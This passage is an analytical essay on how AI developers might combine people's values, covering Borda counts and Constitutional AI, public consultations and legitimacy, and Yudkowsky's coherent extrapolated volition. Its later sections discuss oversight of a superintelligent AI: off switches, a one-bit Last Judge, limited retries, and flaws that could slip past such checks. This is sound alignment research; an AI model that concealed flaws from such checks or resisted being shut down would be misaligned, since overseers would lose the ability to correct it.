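Real training meets these conditions only approximately. Developers don't compare every pair of responses, and a scoring system that has to cover millions of prompts cannot fit each response separately. The third condition is especially important. In the example, A would win if people compared A with B more than four and a half times as often as they compared either with C. Without C, A would win by 55 to 45, so whoever selects the responses can change the winner by adding one that is nobody's favourite.

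B may be a defensible winner. Nobody ranks it last, while 45 people rank A last, so B may be the kind of compromise that random dictatorship overlooks. But the Borda count also rewards lying. If the 55 people who prefer A pretended to like C more than B, A would win with 110 points to C's 100 and B's 90. A society might accept this drawback for the sake of compromise, but here nobody would have decided to accept it.

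Constitutional AI can involve a similar count, with principles in place of people. Each comparison uses a principle drawn from the list, so if 55% of the principles favour the order A, B, C and 45% favour B, C, A, training will tend to favour B. The public's constitution therefore went through two counts. Group-aware consensus determined which principles got in, and training then gave a principle that barely qualified as much weight as the most popular one. Huang and colleagues mention weighting principles by their support as an alternative. They merged similar statements so that an idea wouldn't get extra weight just because several people submitted it.

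*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which is based on OpenAI's survey, combines people's rankings by averaging the position of each response. This always gives the same order as a Borda count. In the euthanasia example, the average positions are 1.90 for A, 1.55 for B and 2.55 for C. Hitzig and colleagues use the combined ranking to test a scoring method, not to train a model, and they invite others to find better ways of combining the answers.

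Their method scores a response by the criteria that participants thought it should meet. In a follow-up study, people preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time. Some criteria contradict each other. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include relevant Islamic context. A shorter version of the data keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants.

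### Equal say or good results?

Political philosophers disagree about whether an equal say matters in itself or only because of the decisions it leads to. Jeremy Waldron defends an equal say. He argues that people who disagree about justice still need common laws, and that majority voting respects these people because it gives each person's view as much weight as possible while weighting everyone's equally. He therefore opposes letting judges strike down laws for violating rights. Judges also disagree about rights and settle their disagreements by voting, so he thinks their review only reduces the number of voters.

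OpenAI's internal review resembles the courts that Waldron criticises, since a small group could set aside what many participants wanted. But he probably would not accept the participants as a substitute for the public, because a company had chosen all thousand of them and nobody else could vote or replace them. He might also object to group-aware consensus, because about a tenth of the participants could block a statement that everyone else supported if they all belonged to the smaller group.

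Thomas Christiano also defends equal say, but on the grounds that a society must treat people's interests as equally important, and in a way they can see. Everyone is biased towards their own interests and makes mistakes about other people's, so those without a vote would have good reason to doubt that the rulers, however wise, were treating them as equals. By the same reasoning, a majority that takes away a minority's vote or basic freedoms openly treats its members as inferior, and its decision has no authority.

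On this view, it matters that people can see how their answers count. Huang and colleagues published their data and the code for producing the constitution, so others could check the selection. A Borda count would be harder to defend if nobody knew about it. OpenAI lists legitimacy as a concern because people may find the automated parts of its process hard to interpret.

Richard Arneson rejects the idea that anyone has a basic right to an equal say. A vote is a form of power over other people, and he thinks people are entitled to such power only if giving it to them leads to the best results. If a company's constitution and the public's led to equally good results in every respect, he would see no reason of justice to prefer the public's. He would see the public constitution's lower bias scores as a better argument for it than the equal votes used to write it, and its lower harmlessness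 rating as an argument against it. On his view, OpenAI would be right to refuse tailored political content if the harm were great enough, however many participants wanted it.

Waldron replies that people disagree about which results are best, so they cannot use good results to decide who should rule. Arneson can answer that people also disagree about whether everyone should have an equal say. If disagreement rules out one standard, it is hard to see why it doesn't rule out the other. Xannon and Zaire faced the same regress with the pie, and Waldron's position avoids it only if equal say needs less justification than the alternatives.

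David Estlund combines the two approaches. If fairness were all that mattered, he argues, people could toss a coin between two policies instead of voting, since no one would have more influence over the result than anyone else. He thinks a decision has authority if the procedure behind it is acceptable to all reasonable points of view and tends to decide better than chance. A particular decision can have authority even if it is wrong, as a jury's verdict can. But Estlund doesn't think the wisest should rule, because even if some people know best, others can reasonably disagree about who they are, and being right doesn't entitle anyone to be in charge.

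Estlund's test is hard to apply to the two consultations. Participants in the first voted on statements without debating them, and participants in the second judged single conversations without weighing the wider effects, so there is reason to doubt that either procedure tends to decide well. There is no record of past successes and no agreed list of right answers to check the results against. OpenAI's reviewers may have known more than the participants about political manipulation, but Estlund would still ask why that entitled them to the final decision.

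All four philosophers write mainly about governments, and someone could object that an AI company is more like a newspaper. Readers don't vote on a newspaper's opinions, because they can buy another paper, and people who dislike Claude's values can use another model. This objection is reasonable for matters such as tone, but a model that writes tailored political messages affects voters who never chose to use it. If one AI had enough power to shape everyone's future, nobody could switch to a competitor, so the case for an equal say would be much stronger.

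Another possibility is to use decisions voters have already made. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) proposes designing AI systems to follow laws that came from legitimate institutions, as a minimum standard alongside other approaches. Waldron would probably approve of where these rules come from. But an assistant might run on a server in one country, serve a user in a second and affect someone in a third, so somebody would have to decide which country's laws it should follow.

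### Accepting decisions after a fair hearing

A company might also consult people in the hope that they will accept decisions they dislike. In 1984, the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 residents of Chicago about their dealings with the police and courts, and interviewed about half of them again a year later. People's views of these authorities depended more on whether they thought they had been treated fairly than on whether the result had favoured them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) summarises such research as showing that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when authorities explain them in a way that conveys neutrality, respect and a chance to be heard. But surveys can't fully establish the cause, because people who already trust the police may be more likely to describe their treatment as fair.

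In a 1990 experiment, the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students targets for a task. Some students could express their views before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and others not at all. Students who could speak beforehand considered the procedure fairest, but even those who could speak only afterwards considered it fairer than did those who couldn't speak at all.

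In 2010, the economist Benjamin Olken reported an experiment in 49 Indonesian villages that were choosing development projects. Some villages, selected at random, held a direct vote, and the others held meetings of representatives. The method had only a small effect on which projects the villages chose, but people who could vote were much more satisfied and more willing to contribute.

In 2019, the political scientist Peter Esaiasson and colleagues reported many experiments on how people respond to public decisions. Fair procedures made people more willing to accept a decision, but whether they got the result they wanted had by far the strongest influence.

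It is unclear how much of this applies to AI. The people whose satisfaction rose in Olken's villages could vote, whereas almost no users of ChatGPT or Claude have taken part in a consultation, and many have probably never heard of one. Abiri also thinks there are limits to what a company can achieve with its own fair procedures. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews decisions about what people may post, can help justify how Meta applies its rules, but it cannot justify Meta having so much power over public speech. Abiri recommends giving more of the rule-making to institutions people already recognise, explaining rules in familiar terms and letting people challenge decisions before an impartial reviewer.

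Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean people's belief that power is rightful. That belief can be mistaken, as it is among the women in Yancy's example who accept half portions. The students who spoke too late show how easily a consultation could create a mistaken belief. A developer could ask for comments on a document it did not intend to change, and people might still think better of the process. Outsiders can check for this by comparing what participants asked for with what the developer changed, but only if the developer publishes both.

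## Coherent extrapolated volition: equal weight for everyone alive

A public consultation records what people want now, including wishes that rest on mistakes or that they would be ashamed of on reflection. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, is meant to correct those faults before combining people's wishes. Yudkowsky did not explain how to build an AI that could do this, and nobody knows how. But he described the procedure in some detail and defended it largely on grounds of fairness.

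### What the AI would compute

The AI would start with a model of each person's mind and extrapolate it in four ways:

- The person knows more. Fred, who asked for box A, learns that the diamond is in box B.
- The person thinks faster. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks finds a simpler way after another week's thought.
- The person is more as they wish to be. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. The extrapolated Fred would be horrified by the plan, so killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.
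- The person has grown up longer with other people. The AI models how people influence one another, not what each would become "alone in a padded cell".

These forecasts can be unreliable, so the AI keeps track of three quantities. Spread is how unpredictable a person's volition is. For example, there might be a 30% chance they will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, for example when a person would refuse a banana if they had one and complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now. Fred would accept the point about box B at once, but he might find the wishes of a much wiser Fred incomprehensible.

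Next, the AI measures coherence, or how far people's extrapolated volitions agree. Coherence rises when more people want the same thing, want it more strongly, or base that wish on more settled views. It falls when more people oppose that thing, though muddled opposition counts for less. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might therefore outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky calls his measures of spread, muddle and distance ad hoc and gives no formula for combining them.

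The AI acts only where people's extrapolated volitions cohere, and it needs more agreement to steer people into a particular future than to keep them out of one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If humanity's volition is too chaotic to extrapolate at all, the AI should shut down safely.

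The result can also replace the procedure. CEV is only an initial dynamic, which the AI uses to ask what code humanity would want to run. The answer might be a better way of extrapolating people, a constitution, or no AI at all. In *Collective Volition*, an email to a discussion list, Yudkowsky (2004) adds that the AI should ask what extrapolated humankind would decide, not what it would want. An AI that only tried to satisfy people's wants could alter people until they were easy to satisfy.

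Two days after writing about coherence, Yudkowsky changed his mind about part of it. If replacing the procedure required very wide agreement, people might be stuck with the programmers' first attempt, because removing that requirement would itself take very wide agreement. He therefore made the rules about coherence optional, so that a sufficiently strong majority might rewrite the procedure. This makes the programmers' mistakes easier to correct, but it also weakens a safeguard. A minority's firm "no" counts for a lot under the original rules, but under the revised ones the majority may be able to take that power away.

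### Advice with the adviser's name deleted

Yudkowsky includes everyone mainly because he thinks the programmers don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else. He imagines an objector, Dennis, who thinks it fair that he should own the world and so calls CEV unfair. Yudkowsky replies that he will listen to anyone's advice on what the AI should do, but will delete the adviser's own name before reading it. Dennis then can't recommend giving the world to Dennis. At most, he can recommend giving it to whoever demands it, but he wouldn't want a programmer to follow that advice, because someone else might demand it first.

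Deleting names is not enough, since Dennis could still recommend giving the world to himself by describing himself as the tallest man in his street. A more serious difficulty is that advice such as "follow the Qur'an" names nobody. Yudkowsky deals with this by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who are cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what they would advise an atheistic American Jew to do if he were writing a superintelligence. He would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an, so they need advice that he could accept and that might still rescue him from his errors. They tell him to work out what he would want if he knew more and thought faster. Because they don't fully trust even this improved version of him, they also tell him to include the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thinks that he and the al-Qaeda programmers should all follow this same advice.

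This resembles Rawls's veil of ignorance, but it hides much less. The terrorists keep their religion and accept the procedure partly because they expect everyone's extrapolated volition to embrace Islam. The argument can therefore appeal to people with very different beliefs, but not to a fanatic who is certain of having made no mistakes.

The name-deletion rule also allows many procedures. Random dictatorship, equal separate domains and an ordinary worldwide vote all treat people alike without mentioning anyone's name. The rule excludes Dennis's plan, just as equal treatment excluded his claim to the whole pie, but justifying CEV requires further arguments.

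One such argument, based on moral progress, is that a worldwide vote today could make our moral mistakes permanent. If the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence and given it their values, it might still be arranging glorious deaths in battle. Yudkowsky wants a procedure that would also have worked well for the ancient Greeks, and thinks this requires extrapolating how people's views would change.

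### Two scientists and an electron

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's proposal, compares people who disagree about values to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Millikan believes it is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and Nannikan believes it is 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴ grams. Each would object to an AI programmed with the other's figure, and neither would be happy with a compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ grams. But they could both accept an AI that works out the mass from the evidence, using probability theory and a preference for simple explanations, even though they expect it to reach different answers.

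In the same way, people who disagree about bullfighting might all accept an AI that computes what humanity would want on reflection, and they would then have less reason to fight over who builds it. *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future* describes a group of researchers who often say that it shouldn't matter who does the job, as long as they do it correctly. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a joke, offering to use thirteen dice to generate any random numbers that might influence an AI's development and then auction the dice on eBay.

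The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the mass of an electron doesn't depend on who measures it. If ten more physicists joined the project, Millikan's figure would still be right and the compromise would still be wrong by a factor of a thousand. But CEV's answer depends on whose minds the AI extrapolates, so adding a billion people could change it. Two people who agree completely about the method can therefore still have a reason to fight over whom to include.

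Arbital accepts that people's extrapolated volitions will probably differ, and makes a more limited argument. Suppose Alice wants the AI to follow her volition instead of Bob's, and needs support from Carol, Dennis and Evelyn. They will support her only if they expect her volition to be closer to theirs than Bob's is. Arbital asks why the AI shouldn't then extrapolate everyone's volition.

Some people could have a good reason to leave others out. If Alice, Carol and Dennis share a religion that the other two people in their group reject, they can expect a result more to their liking if they extrapolate only their own volitions. Ignorance of the result protects an agreement to include everyone only while people can't guess whether the result will favor them. According to Arbital, agreement is easier before the AI has produced an answer.

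### Would extrapolated people agree?

Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect some agreement. Many disputes depend on factual mistakes, which more knowledge would correct, or on bad solutions, which more thought would improve. Others come from impulses that would matter less if people were more like the people they wished to be. He also thinks that love adds up across people while hatred cancels out. Israelis and Palestinians may hate each other, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so the two men's wishes reinforce each other like the light in a laser.

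Whether hatred cancels out depends on who hates whom. Suppose there are ten groups of equal size, and each hates only the next. The first group, 10% of the population, supports a plan to harm the second, and the second group, also 10%, opposes it, so the plan does not cohere. But if nine of the groups all hate the tenth, 90% of the population supports harming it. Counting everyone equally would not cancel out that hatred, so Yudkowsky would have to rely on knowledge and reflection to remove it.

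CEV needs less agreement than its critics sometimes assume. A commenter in the online discussion *People are happy, by definition, if their actual values are fulfilled* distinguishes the strong claim that everyone's extrapolated volition is the same from the weak claim that people's volitions only overlap somewhere. Arbital's account of CEV needs only the weak claim. On that account, people would agree that they don't want a superintelligence to turn them into paperclips, but would still disagree about pizza toppings, which the AI should leave alone.

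In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) reject the idea that a society has some deep and perhaps hidden objective that everyone's better self would endorse, so that all disagreements are really misunderstandings. They cite Yudkowsky's 2004 essay as an example of this idea. They argue that people live together despite disagreements that no argument would remove, because they have ways of settling conflicts. Trying to align everyone may mean that one group imposes its values on the others.

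Leibo and colleagues have a good case against the strong claim. But if many conflicts would survive any amount of reflection, CEV as first described would not force a solution. Yudkowsky says that "humanity doesn't want anything coherent" is a possible result, and that programmers must not change the question just to get an answer. He would let them try only a few reasonable definitions of what humanity wants, such as one that extrapolates somewhat further.

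Even if the weak claim is true, the agreement may settle little. An AI that only prevents extinction does not give everyone equal weight, because whoever already has power makes the remaining decisions. If extrapolated humanity could not agree about land ownership, for instance, the landowners would keep their land. Requiring more agreement for positive changes than for vetoes further favors those who already have power. CEV would answer Leibo and colleagues' question of how people can live together only if extrapolated people agreed on a way to settle their conflicts.

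### Who belongs in the extrapolation base?

Yudkowsky would extrapolate all human beings who are alive when the AI starts. Arbital considers adding other beings and gives reasons against each addition.

| Possible addition | Reasons against adding them |
|---|---|
| Mammals | It could be a mistake that people would later regret. Extrapolated animals might want very strange things. Some people don't care about animals and may think it unjust to give them weight. |
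| All sapient beings in the universe | Many of them might have volitions as alien to us as a parasitic wasp's. Humans can add them later. They are not here to protest. |
| Humans who have died | "Everyone alive" is a simple boundary that covers everyone in the current political process. The living can add the dead later. The dead cannot protest. |

Arbital admits that some of these reasons would also justify leaving out every human except the programmers. If caring about animals might be a mistake, so might caring about other people, and the programmers could trust their own extrapolated volitions to include everyone if that is right. The difference, according to Arbital, is that other humans, unlike cows, can support the project, allow it to go ahead, or get angry with people who seem to be taking over the world.

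That reason is strategic because it depends on the trouble people could cause. Taken alone, it would also exclude babies and uncontacted tribes who have never heard of AI. Arbital argues for including them, mainly because ignoring powerless people who are alive seems much worse than ignoring the dead. They will also live in the future the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence if the AI ignored them, and including them keeps the boundary simple.

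An isolated tribe has no relatives who could complain to the programmers, so apart from simplicity, the only reasons to include it are moral. Those reasons seem to apply to a cow too, since it is also alive, powerless and likely to be affected by what the AI does. Strategic reasons alone would leave out both the tribe and the cow. Arbital reaches "all living humans" by using moral reasons to include people and strategic reasons to exclude animals. Gauthier's bargaining theory is more consistent but harsher, because it excludes anyone who has nothing to offer.

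One reply on Arbital's behalf is that leaving animals out of the extrapolation base does not mean ignoring their welfare. The AI will protect animals if enough people would care about them on reflection. Someone who wants this more than others do may have to use up some of their own influence on it, which is fair to those who disagree, according to Arbital. Yudkowsky similarly expects extrapolated humans to decide whether chimpanzees should become citizens. Starting with only humans may also be easier to correct, since animals that outvoted humans might never give up their votes.

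This position is weakest if humans decide against including the animals. Arbital says that including them would then not have been right. Its underlying theory identifies what is right with what the speaker would want on reflection, so there is no separate standard by which a human speaker's extrapolated volition could be wrong about cows. In Rawls's terms, this treats the decision as pure procedural justice, like the result of a fair bet. But the gamblers all took part in the bet, whereas the cows have no part in this decision.

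Seth Baum shows that the outcome can depend heavily on who counts. In one poll, a majority of Americans opposed various technologies for enhancing humans. If only present-day humans count, their extrapolated volitions might rule out creating "posthumans", but posthumans would presumably vote to exist if they counted. Future generations could vastly outnumber the living, and so could AIs, because anyone with enough computers can copy them. Giving every copy a vote would soon make humans a small minority, while giving copies no vote would exclude beings who might be as thoughtful as humans, merely because there were too many of them.

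Even giving equal weight to everyone alive is open to abuse. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could manipulate a society's combined values to bias an AI that follows them. With CEV, the crudest way to do this would be to change who is alive when the AI starts. For example, a government could give its own values more weight by killing its opponents.

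### Why should the powerful accept equal weight?

Arbital calls extrapolating everyone's volition the obvious "Schelling point", an option people are likely to settle on without discussion because it stands out. Even *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, which argues for extrapolating only a chosen group, agrees that including everyone fully meets this description. People who had to name a smaller group without consulting one another would probably name different groups.

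A comment printed below Arbital's article disputes this. Its five characters each defend a different way of assigning weight:

- Alice wants equal weight for everyone now alive.
- Bob wants equal weight for every creature whose volition an AI could plausibly extrapolate.
- Carol, who is rich, wants weight in proportion to people's current influence.
- Dennis, who is old-fashioned, wants equal weight for every human who has ever lived.
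- Evelyn, who has many children, wants weight for the people who would have existed in future generations.

The differences are large. Demographers estimate that more than 100 billion people have lived, so Dennis's rule would leave the living with less than a tenth of the weight. The commenter thinks none of the five rules stands out enough to settle the argument.

Arbital's aim of avoiding conflict makes Alice's position harder to defend. The commenter suggests that the natural way to stop people from fighting is to give each of them enough influence that they gain nothing by refusing to cooperate. Equal weight gives almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved in AI a reason to refuse, because it takes away most of their current influence.

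Suppose an investor believes that refusing to cooperate gives her a 1% chance of controlling the future and a 99% chance of ending up with nothing. If she cooperates and everyone gets equal weight, she would have about one eight-billionth of the influence. If she cares only about how much of the future follows her values, refusing gives her 80 million times as much on average. But if she mainly wants a long and happy life, and CEV would give her one, refusing means a 99% chance of losing it.

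Arbital's supporters can hope that most people are like the second investor, because a superintelligence could make everyone so well off that shares hardly matter. The commenter agrees about people's own lives. But many people also care about the rest of the world, as Bob did about the bulls, and extra wealth doesn't make those wishes compatible. *CEV*, a critique by a utilitarian, predicts that CEV will almost certainly never happen, because power politics, economics and natural selection shape the world more than moral philosophers do.

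The commenter also asks what a person should do if they became dictator of the world tomorrow and wanted to treat people decently. They could divide all resources equally or leave everything as it is, and people would have reasonable objections to either. Leaving things as they are respects what people already have, some of it honestly earned, while dividing resources equally keeps accidents of birth from determining what people get.

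The dictator has to choose between Barry's two ideas of justice. If the aim is terms that everyone has a selfish reason to accept, Carol's rule is the natural choice, and it weights people by how much trouble they could cause. If the aim is impartiality, Alice's rule is much better, but the powerful may refuse it, and Bob can ask why impartiality should stop at humans. The arguments from peace and fairness therefore support different weights, but Arbital uses both to defend equal weight for everyone alive.

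Equal weight has a practical advantage over weight by influence, because counting people is easier than measuring power. Under Carol's rule, people would argue over whether a senator outweighs a billionaire, and would compete for influence before the count. This supports Alice's rule over Carol's, but it doesn't show that Carol would gain by giving in. Someone replied to the comment by pointing to new sections in Arbital's article, including the one on the extrapolation base, but doubted that they would satisfy the critic.

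Yudkowsky strongly dislikes the idea of weighting people by wisdom or kindness, though it might seem better than either rule. Programmers who chose the test of wisdom would be taking over the world by proxy, as al-Qaeda's programmers would be if they extrapolated only the wise men they had chosen. If the best people alive are wiser than the rest, he would rather extrapolate everyone in the direction of greater wisdom.

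### Choices that come before the AI's answer

CEV doesn't spare its designers Baum's three decisions about standing, measurement and aggregation, and extrapolating people makes measurement especially difficult.

More reflection may not improve people's views. Baum mentions the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded after careful thought that it is wrong to have children, which would mean letting humanity die out. Few people believe this before they study philosophy. Whether someone has reason to prefer extrapolation to common sense, at least in this case, depends on whether they think Benatar is right, so choosing either method favours one side.

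Yudkowsky's decision to extrapolate people "farther together" also needs a defence. He expects social life to make people nicer, but Baum points out that groups can also become conformist and favour their own members, and that people working largely alone produced much of the best moral philosophy. The programmers would have to decide how much company the extrapolated people have and how long they think.

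To combine the results, the AI also needs a common scale for the strength of people's preferences. *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), a blog post, argues that a version of Arrow's theorem still applies when preferences have strengths. Commenters replied that this version assumes there is no fixed scale for comparing different people's preferences. An AI with such a scale could, they argued, add up everyone's preferences, but somebody has to choose the scale.

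One natural choice is to score each person's worst option as 0 and best option as 1. Suppose Ann and Bea slightly prefer plan A to plan B, Carl strongly prefers B, and all three dread a catastrophe.

| | Ann | Bea | Carl | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Plan B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Catastrophe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Plan B wins when the catastrophe is on the list. If the programmers leave it off, each person's less favoured plan becomes their worst option and scores 0, so Plan A wins by 2 to 1. The winner changes even though nobody's wishes have changed and nobody wanted the catastrophe.

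In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky suggests an auction in which everyone has the same amount of money to spend on getting what they want and preventing what they don't. Nobody could get more weight just by having more intense desires. But an equal budget already assumes that people should count equally, so the auction can't prove it. Baum raises a further problem with "protected" values, which people refuse to trade for anything. If one driver thinks no one may ever pollute excessively and another thinks no one may ever restrict driving, an AI might find that both preferences are infinitely strong. Capping them would make a calculation possible but would misrepresent what both drivers believe.

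Baum concludes that methods like CEV can at most reduce how far designers impose their own views. Yudkowsky hopes that the initial procedure will matter less as people's extrapolated volitions revise it. Different initial procedures might all lead to the same final one, or to several that each approve of themselves, as Koray's dictatorships do. Yudkowsky says he would not mind which of these humanity got, as long as it was "a Nice Place to Live". Applying this outcome-based standard would require someone to look at the result before the AI acts on it.

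## If extrapolated humanity chose something terrible: checking the outcome

Yudkowsky describes an outcome that he would not call nice but considers "a real possibility" under his proposal. Suppose the AI extrapolates everyone and finds that only 20% of people care about others. Selfishness would stop the other 80% from voting for a future in which they suffer. But they might vote to let anyone with computing power do whatever they like with it, including creating and torturing innocent artificial minds. That rule would harm none of the voters, so only the 20% would have a reason to oppose it.

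The procedure permits this outcome because extrapolation corrects only ignorance, poor reasoning and failures to live up to one's own ideals. Someone who knows exactly what torture is, doesn't care, and doesn't wish to care has none of these faults. The victims have no vote because the extrapolation base contains only humans who are alive when the AI starts, and the victims are minds that do not exist yet. One argument for limiting the base this way was that humans could add other beings later. Here the majority has a reason never to add the victims, since they would vote against being tortured.

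The 20% could object on the victims' behalf, and a strong objection might prevail. But under Yudkowsky's revised rules, the 80% could take that power away, and might even make sure that the others also grew up selfish. Arbital discusses a harsher case, in which 90% of people want to own artificial minds as slaves and enjoy it so much that their wishes outweigh even those of a passionate minority.

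Having a vote does not necessarily protect victims either. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Thomas Cederborg imagines a majority of 51% who agree about everything and think it would be mildly nice to hurt the other 49% as much as possible. A Condorcet rule would pick the harm, however little the majority cares, because it wins every two-way vote by 51 to 49. An AI that added up preferences would refuse if each person in the majority gained 1 unit and each person in the minority lost 1,000. But it would still count the suffering of artificial minds only to the extent that some voter cared about it. Cederborg adds that in ordinary politics, a narrow majority that barely cared would not risk a civil war to oppress so many people, but a superintelligence could remove that risk.

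Yudkowsky thinks a selfish majority is unlikely because the wish to be a better person seems universal to him, but he calls this reasoning worthless. Dale and Saad are less hopeful in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. Given humanity's moral record, they think aligning AI with human preferences might as easily cause a catastrophe as avert one. *Position* cites a UNICEF estimate that adults use violent discipline on about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 in a given month. Extrapolation might change that, because parents who hit their children often believe it does them good, and evidence can refute this belief. It might not change a person who tortures artificial minds for fun, because that person need not believe anything false.

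### Refusing the result without changing it

Yudkowsky refuses to guard against a terrible outcome by writing a bill of rights into the AI before it starts, because he thinks this would amount to taking over the world. He would not want al-Qaeda's programmers to write in the rights they consider sacred, so he does not allow himself to write in his own. He also expects that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

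He guesses that extrapolated humanity will adopt a bill of rights anyway, perhaps one that binds every later generation. He also predicts that people will then say he should never have left those rights to a vote. He would still leave them to a vote, because the AI can only learn which rights are inalienable from human minds, and humans disagree.

However, he does not think the programmers have to run whatever the extrapolation produces: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." They may shut the AI down, vote among themselves on whether to do so, or leave the decision to someone else. People who decline to take part in a plan are not imposing one of their own.

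Yudkowsky says that stopping in time leaves humanity no worse off than before, but that depends on what happens next. He warns in the same essay that a carelessly built AI is on course to destroy the Earth. If a rival is about to launch one, refusing to run a flawed but survivable result could affect everyone as much as steering would.

### One bit and three attempts

The person with the off switch would be a Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness. The judge looks at the future the AI predicts and returns a single bit, 1 for "go ahead" or 0 for "stop". Arbital suggests putting a volunteer judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that the programmers learn that the judge refused but not why. If the judge could send back comments, the programmers could keep adjusting the AI until the judge liked everything about the future, which would in effect let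 the judge choose it.

After a refusal, the programmers could try another definition of what humanity wants. They might extrapolate an idealised generic human, with or without a push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts. He says that trying many acceptable definitions to find one that suits the programmers would be gerrymandering.

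He measures the programmers' influence over the future in bits, where choosing among N options takes log₂ N bits. Picking one of three definitions therefore gives them log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of influence, or 2 bits if shutting down for good counts as a fourth option. Picking one of sixteen definitions gives them 4 bits.

This limits the number of options but not how much they differ. A single bit could decide whether the future contains slavery. Programmers who offered three definitions that all led to their own religion would use few bits and still get everything they wanted. The limit is useful only if they choose the definitions honestly.

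Arbital gives another reason to distrust repeated attempts. The one that finally passes may be the first whose flaws are all hidden. Suppose the programmers stop at the first attempt that passes, and each attempt has a 10% chance of being good, a 10% chance of being terrible in a way the judge can't see, and an 80% chance of being visibly terrible.

| Attempts allowed | Influence from picking one | Good result | Hidden disaster | Nothing runs |
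|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 3 | 1.6 bits | 24.4% | 24.4% | 51.2% |
| 16 | 4 bits | 48.6% | 48.6% | 2.8% |

More attempts make it likelier that something will pass, but whatever passes is still as likely to be a disaster as a success.

### What the ancient Greeks would have vetoed

Even an honest judge might reject a good future. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build an AI to carry out their extrapolated volition and are horrified to find in its plans that nobody will die gloriously in battle. If they overrule the AI, their descendants will be stuck with the values of ancient Greece. But refusing on principle to look at the plans is also risky, because the AI may have a fault that they could have noticed and that leads it to turn their world into paperclips.

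Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans in 1800. The abolitionists would be glad that slavery had ended, but most would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a mistake if it led there. He is certain that even a very good future would contain something that horrified us. A Last Judge might see weeping parents whose babies an AI had sent off to private universes, along with wise philosophical arguments for doing so. Yudkowsky doesn't expect that to happen, but he doubts he would judge ten such cases correctly.

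A judge therefore needs some way to tell a wicked future from a strange one. One possible test is whether anyone in it is suffering against their will. By this test, the judge from 1800 would accept interracial marriage, where the couple are happy and only onlookers object, but would reject slavery and the torture of artificial minds. This seems better than relying on disgust, but it is still a standard for outcomes, and it comes from the judge, not from extrapolated humanity. A Greek who thought a long, comfortable life shameful would want a different test.

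An off switch therefore treats extrapolation like one of Rawls's trials, which can reach the wrong verdict, and not like a fair bet.

### A vote by the people who built it

Arbital's later scheme is meant to avoid relying on a living judge's prejudices. The AI also extrapolates the volitions of the people who contributed to the project, weighted by how much they contributed, and uses the results to check the outcome.

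1. The AI extrapolates everyone, deleting any worry about the coming check so that the threat of a veto can't influence the answer. The extrapolated contributors vote yes or no on the result. They may not hold out for something they would like better, only reject a result that is too horrible to allow. If they vote yes, the AI carries it out.
2. If they vote no, the AI extrapolates everyone again. This time it discards any decision-making that, given unchecked power, would neither extrapolate other people's volitions nor care about their welfare. The contributors vote on this fallback, and the AI carries it out if they approve.
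3. If they reject the fallback too, the AI shuts down safely and people rethink what to do.

The scheme has three possible endings, so the contributors' votes carry at most 1.6 bits of information, the same as Yudkowsky's three attempts. No living person sees the plans, so nobody is tempted to interfere. Extrapolated Greeks might also have outgrown their taste for battle.

But the contributors get a power that nobody else has, even though Yudkowsky originally argued that programmers don't deserve a larger vote than other people. Arbital replies that the usual reasons for giving up control don't apply when 90% of people want slaves. Fairness to the 90% conflicts with fairness to the people they would enslave. The contributors break no promise to the 90%, who by assumption neither supported the project nor chose to permit it, and they have no reason to defer to a process that they would still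 consider wrong after full reflection. They can say that nobody may turn the contributors' power against them, and that fairness doesn't oblige them to run a machine they would regret having built.

This protects the artificial minds only if the contributors care about them. Arbital says its readers are unusually likely to sponsor such a project, or to have chosen not to oppose it, and casts them as the minority who object to slavery. But an investor who hoped to own slaves might also contribute a great deal, and weighting by contribution would then give her more influence over the check.

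### Can the excluded complain?

Arbital claims that the fallback has a kind of poetic justice. Suppose Alice contributed nothing and would ignore everyone else's wishes and welfare if she had the power, but still demands that the AI count her. The contributors can answer that if acting unilaterally is acceptable, they may unilaterally leave her out.

That is a good answer to an Alice whose only principle is that the powerful may do as they please. It is less effective against a zealot who would let unbelievers suffer because he thinks his god commands it. He can say, without contradicting himself, that divine authority permits him to act alone and that the contributors lack that authority, though they will think he is mistaken.

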